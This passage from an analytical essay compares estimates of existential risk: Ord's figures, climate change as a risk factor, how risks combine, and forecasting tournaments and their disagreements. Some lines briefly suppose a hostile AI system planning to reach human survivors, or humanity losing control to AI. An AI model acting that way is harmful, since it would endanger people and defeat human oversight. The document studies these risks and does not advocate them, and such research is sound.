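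Their main argument, which doesn't depend on those numbers, is that scientists have barely studied the worst cases. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed more extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict. The IPCC had published 14 special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change. Researchers are also still finding unexpected risks. In one model, large banks of low cloud suddenly break up and add about 8°C of warming, although this would take around 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level.

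Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophic climate scenarios deserve study but argued that research and public debate already overemphasise them, especially RCP 8.5. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp's group argued that catastrophic risks are still neglected. Both sides can be right, because many studies assume very high emissions but few of them examine how the resulting damage could bring down a society.

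The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) reported that coral reefs have passed their tipping point, after which the damage feeds on itself, and may functionally collapse within a decade. It adds that some other systems are close to their limits. This is serious for people who depend on reefs, and it shows that modest warming can cause lasting change, but it doesn't explain how climate change could cause human extinction.

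### Climate change as a risk factor

*Existential Change* objects that some authors replace the question of whether climate change is an existential risk with the easier question of whether it will make the Earth uninhabitable. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is mostly an answer to the easier question. He also gave Wiblin and colleagues a rough guess at the indirect effects, saying that climate change might add between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, less than great-power war would. *Climate change problem profile* quotes a guess of about 1 in 1,000, the bottom of that range.

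In Ord's account, climate change raises other risks mainly because floods, migration and disputes over emissions would use up money, attention and goodwill that governments need for other problems. If this strain makes the risk from AI a tenth higher than it would otherwise be, climate change accounts for about 0.9 of the 10 percentage points Ord assigns to AI risk.

He is more sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two disasters together do what neither could do alone. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Interactions with small risks don't add much either. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. If the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic is normally 1 in 10,000, the possibility of extreme warming adds about 1 in 22,000.

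Multiplying the disasters' separate probabilities is valid only if the disasters are independent, and Kemp and colleagues give reasons to think they wouldn't be. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7% a year at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. By about 2070, some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now, though this estimate assumes higher emissions than Ord now expects. Many of those places are in politically fragile countries, so hunger, migration and war might well happen together. If two disasters each had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, but the first raised the chance of the second to 1 in 10, the chance of both would be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

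Kemp's group also warns of "latent risk", a danger that becomes active only after something else goes wrong. A rich country can adapt to a hotter climate by importing food and building sea walls, but the survivors of a nuclear war might not be able to do either. Ord's low figure for nuclear war depends on survivors being able to rebuild, so this possibility deserves more attention than the maths of double catastrophes suggests.

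### Is a list the wrong approach?

Arnscheidt and colleagues, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, argue that early work on global catastrophic risk concentrated on hazards and neglected vulnerability and amplification, the process by which a shock grows as it spreads. For example, when one container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, it disrupted trade far from Egypt. Trade links normally protect countries from local shortages, but they can also spread a large failure. Governments can make this worse by banning food exports when prices rise, which pushes prices up further.

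This view, like the "boring apocalypse" of Liu and colleagues, allows for a collapse with no single fatal hazard. A drought might cause a food crisis, which brings down several governments and leads to a war that interrupts medical supplies during an epidemic. A list of hazards would leave out the connections between these events. Some mass extinctions fit this pattern. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck a world that huge volcanic eruptions had already strained.

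But a list of hazards still shows which ones could be fatal. The breakdown of world trade would kill many people, but it would not by itself kill farmers who feed themselves or stop their descendants from rebuilding. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins call extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined. Some event in the chain would have to reach nearly everyone or prevent recovery, and engineered germs and hostile AI are much more likely to do that than disrupted trade. Ord's subtraction can also be applied to vulnerabilities. For example, one could estimate how much the total risk would fall if every country could feed itself for two years. The systemic critics are right that he has barely begun to do this.

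The dispute is partly about evidence that nobody has collected. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues say there is no way to verify the claim that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity, and propose a framework for studying its indirect effects. Kemp's group suggests running standard disaster scenarios through detailed models of trade, finance and food. If shocks in the models usually died out, or spread but left several regions able to feed themselves, interactions would add little existential risk. If moderate shocks regularly caused failures everywhere, the systemic critics would have a much stronger case.

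Researchers could use history to study the other links. They could compare how carefully governments handled dangerous germs and weapons in tense and calm years, which would test Ord's idea that rivalry makes other risks worse. They could also study whether societies hit by a second disaster soon after a first took longer to recover, or never did. Past societies didn't have electricity grids or nuclear weapons, but such a study would replace some guesses about recovery with data.

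## What the cases share, and how far forecasters disagree

The dangers in Ord's table have little in common physically, but the weakest part of the case for each is the claim that it would kill everyone or stop the survivors from ever rebuilding. That is much harder to show than how a nuclear war, an engineered disease or a hostile AI system might kill hundreds of millions, which people can describe fairly well. Forecasters also disagree more about that claim than about the disasters themselves, and group medians for the chance of human extinction by 2100 range from 1% to 19%.

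### The cases side by side

| Case | Could anyone intend the harm? | Track record | Path to extinction | What the probability rests on | Trend since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and eruptions | No | 200,000 years of survival | Plausible for the largest asteroids, doubtful for eruptions | Survival record and counts of past events | Little change |
| Nuclear war | Yes, though few would want extinction | Two bombs used in war, several near misses | None known with present arsenals | Judgement about war, climate and crop models | Up |
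| Climate change | No | About two centuries of industrial emissions | None known | Allowance for unknown mechanisms | Down |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | Laboratory leaks and small attacks | Disputed, with details kept secret | Judgement | Mixed |
| AI | Yes, including perhaps the AI itself | None for AI beyond human level | Several proposed, all disputed | Judgement and surveys | Mixed |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, once someone can make them | None | Plausible if they can spread in the wild | No published figure | Identified in 2024 |
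| Unforeseen dangers | Unknown | About one new danger every 12 years | Unknown | Judgement | Unknown |

The trends for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI are Ord's judgments from February 2024. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed by that much. New START has since expired, which fits his judgment on nuclear war.

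The largest probabilities have the least evidence behind them. AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and "other anthropogenic risks" make up 98% of the sum of Ord's figures, and none of the four has a record from which to calculate a rate.

Intent matters because, unlike an asteroid, a person who wanted to kill everyone or a hostile AI system could plan how to reach the survivors in shelters and isolated communities who would otherwise keep the species going.

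### Working out the total

Ord's entries add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is somewhat lower:

P(total) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability of one entry, and the product is the chance of escaping all of them. With Ord's figures, the total risk is about 18%, which he rounds to 1 in 6. Adding the probabilities overstates the total risk because it counts some futures twice, such as one in which both an engineered disease and an AI system were on course to end humanity.

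| Risks counted | Total over a century |
|---|---|
| Everything in Ord's table | 17.8% |
| Everything except AI | 8.7% |
| Everything except AI and engineered pandemics | 5.6% |
| Only nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.3% |
| Only natural risks | 0.01% |

Someone who rejects Ord's estimates for AI, biotechnology and unknown dangers is therefore left with 0.3%, still 30 times his total for natural risks. This supports his main claim less than it seems to, because much of the 0.3% is an allowance for mechanisms nobody has found. If the three estimates that make up the 0.3% were all ten times too high, the ratio would fall to 3.

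Removing the AI risk would lower the total by about 9 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 in the table, because some of the futures saved would be lost to something else. This effect grows as the risks get larger. If someone puts the risk from AI at 95% and accepts Ord's other figures, eliminating every other danger would lower the total only from 95.4% to 95%. With Ord's 10% for AI, it would lower the total by nearly 8 points.

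The risks probably aren't independent, since a world of hostile governments would handle both pandemics and AI badly. Two independent risks of 10% each give a 19% chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose instead that governments are equally likely to cooperate or not, and that each risk is 2% if they do and 18% if they don't. Each risk still averages 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 18.4%, because the catastrophes are more likely to occur in the same futures. Eliminating one risk would lower that chance by 8.4 points. Ensuring that governments cooperated would lower it by 14.4 points, to about 4%.

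At the extreme, every other catastrophe might occur only in futures that AI would have ruined anyway. Ord's total risk would then be 10%, and eliminating engineered pandemics alone would not lower it. Dependence between the risks can move his total only between 10% and 19%, but it can change the value of working on a particular risk much more.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

The closest match to Ord's total comes from the survey at the 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, where the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19%. The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because Ord worked at the institute that ran the survey and the parts of the two totals are quite different. Participants gave nanotechnological weapons 5%, while Ord gave nanotechnology and four other dangers 2% combined. They gave nuclear war 1%, ten times Ord's figure, and AI 5%, half of his.

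Rose Hadshar, who wrote up a later tournament's forecasts of AI risk, lists the survey's median for AI killing a billion people as 5%, the same as its median for AI causing extinction. Taken literally, these answers mean the participants thought an AI disaster on that scale would almost always kill everyone. They were filling in a quick questionnaire at a conference, so they had little opportunity to notice or defend that assumption.

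### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much more careful attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events up to about two years ahead. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts until the end of October.

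Forecasters can't be rewarded after the event for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers paid for persuasive arguments and used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predict what other experts and superforecasters will answer and are scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The organisers hoped that people who understand others' reasoning would also be better at judging the question itself.

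The organisers counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives the median answers beside the earlier estimates. For each cause, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

| Cause | Ord (existential catastrophe by 2120) | 2008 survey (extinction by 2100) | Experts, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | Superforecasters, 2022 (extinction by 2100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
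| AI | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | about 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | about 17% | 19% | 6% | 1% |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters also put the risk from natural causes other than disease at 0.0043%. Ord's estimates should be higher than the others because they cover 20 more years and include outcomes with survivors. For AI, where he counts any future in which people have lost control, this could explain much of the difference. But it can't explain why the nuclear experts gave extinction alone more than five times the probability he gave to existential catastrophe.

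Some of the expert figures come from very few people. Twenty-nine AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists answered the extinction question. The organisers kept extreme pandemics out of the main tournament, in case debate produced dangerous ideas, and asked about them only in separate surveys. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey.

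Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe shows roughly how likely the group thinks such a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone.

| Cause | Experts: catastrophe by 2100 | Share ending in extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Share ending in extinction |
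|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 25% | 2.13% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 33% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

For every cause, experts and superforecasters disagree more about extinction than about catastrophe. The experts' figure for a nuclear catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', but their figure for nuclear extinction is seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

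The widest gap is over engineered disease. The biorisk experts' answers imply that one catastrophe in three would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' answers imply one in 80. Thorstad says Ord never explains the step from catastrophe to extinction. The tournament results don't explain it, because forecasters didn't have to write down their reasons.

### Why the two groups didn't agree

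Four months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

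The format probably made persuasion harder. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the same kind of hype that had disappointed before. He also noticed no one with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the experts he met.

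How people became experts also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and existential risk is one of the movement's main causes. People may also choose a field because it worries them. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, while specialists in other dangers put it at 0.19%, but the nuclear specialists' estimate may be higher because they know more about the risk.

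Different expectations about how fast AI will advance explain part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

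For a second study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two ends of the debate. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. Again neither side moved much, and the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. So the sceptics' low figure for this century partly reflects a belief that the world changes slowly.

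### How their short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

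By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

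Neither record is very reassuring. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Group medians did considerably better, which is a reason to prefer a median to any one person's list, including Ord's. But accuracy on the short-term questions had no significant relationship with people's estimates of existential risk, so we can't use it to decide which group to believe about 2100.

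It does bear on how soon powerful AI will arrive. The organisers chose Nick Bostrom to judge whether human-level AI existed. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would declare by 2030 that it did, and the experts gave 9%. AI's results since then, especially in mathematics, make both figures look low. But a superforecaster who accepted this and kept the rest of their beliefs would raise their estimate of the risk from AI from roughly 0.4% to about 1%, still a tenth of Ord's figure.

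The superforecasters made their estimates before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 the institute asked a few participants again, and they mostly didn't change their answers. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus's users may include more people who already worried about AI.

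The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. Even if humanity survives AI until 2100, that would do little to settle the main dispute. The chance of survival is 97% if the experts are right and 99.6% if the superforecasters are, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

### Where the sceptics agree with Ord

Even the superforecasters rank human-made extinction risk far above natural risk. Their medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered disease add up to about 0.46%, which is about 76 times the total of about 0.006% for natural disease and other natural causes. In Ord's table, the ratio is more than 800 if natural pandemics are included among the natural risks. Without AI, the superforecasters' ratio falls to about 14.

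The pattern is weaker for disasters that most people would survive. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the same three human-made causes add up to about 7% and natural causes to about 1%. Superforecasters considered a natural disease slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill that many people. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has less reason than Ord to neglect natural pandemics.

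These sums are rough, because medians don't have to add up. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, more than twice the sum of their medians for separate causes. Some of the difference may come from dangers the organisers didn't ask about.

Superforecasters and Ord both put AI first among the human-made risks, but they disagree about the order of nuclear war and engineered disease. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered disease to cause extinction, while Ord thinks engineered disease is 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

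### How uncertain the numbers are

Ord says each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. His rounding alone could produce an error of about that size, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2.

Other estimates differ from his by much more. The superforecasters' figure is 26 times lower than Ord's for AI and about 330 times lower for engineered disease. Nuclear war has been a danger for more than seventy years, yet the published estimates of its risk that the Forecasting Research Institute collected range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. Individuals differ even more than groups. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

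A factor of ten either way seems a more realistic margin of error than Ord's for engineered pandemics, and even that may be too narrow for unforeseen risks. A defender of Ord could reply that he was describing his own uncertainty, and that someone who has studied a subject for years may reasonably be more certain than a crowd, but other people have studied these subjects for years too.

If every entry were three times too high, the true total would be about 6%, and if every entry were three times too low, it would be about 47%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but AI makes up so much of the total that an error in its entry would change the total more than errors in all the other entries combined.

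Another problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number seen before making an estimate, even an irrelevant one. The tournament's participants received a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, including Ord's 10%. Four of them were 5%, not far from the experts' eventual 3%. The superforecasters saw the same list but gave far lower estimates, so anchoring can't have determined everyone's answer.

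The way people give their answer can matter far more. In a survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The example probabilities they saw may have caused some of the difference. One of the institute's employees thought tournament participants were less vulnerable to this, since most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still explain most of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters.

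Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed the methods behind such estimates in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*. They compared the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and value for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers often keep quoting poorly made estimates when better methods exist.

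The survival bound is rigorous but covers only natural extinction. Breaking a risk into steps, as Ord does for nuclear war and AI, lets readers see exactly where they disagree, but the estimate for each step is still a guess. The 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament both collected opinions from groups, but the tournament also collected reasons, tested how well participants understood one another, and left a record that others can check. The 19% from 2008 therefore deserves much less weight than the tournament's estimates, though people still quote it beside Ord's total.

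### Whether to base policy on them

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a probability can be justified by past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents, by theory, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, or by personal judgement. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, so only judgement is left, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number. They add that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. They also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

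The tournament supports much of this objection. Skilled people had months, good arguments and a financial incentive, but they still disagreed widely at the end. Their later record doesn't help us choose between them. The objection applies almost as strongly to engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. It applies much less to asteroids, because astronomers have past cases and a theory to work from.

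One reply is that a government that refuses to use a number will still act as if the risk had some size. If it requires no safety testing, it is treating the risk as too small to justify the cost, and an explicit estimate at least lets others challenge that judgement. Another is that some decisions would be the same across the whole range of estimates. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of that risk differed by a factor of eight. Nuclear war came first only when superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers.

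Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that last result, because they favour measures that make sense whichever side is right, such as better monitoring of AI systems. Decisions that require large sacrifices are harder. Stopping the development of advanced AI for twenty years might be justified at a risk of 10% but not at 0.4%, especially if the delay postponed new medicines. Governments can't determine from the available estimates which figure is closer to the truth.
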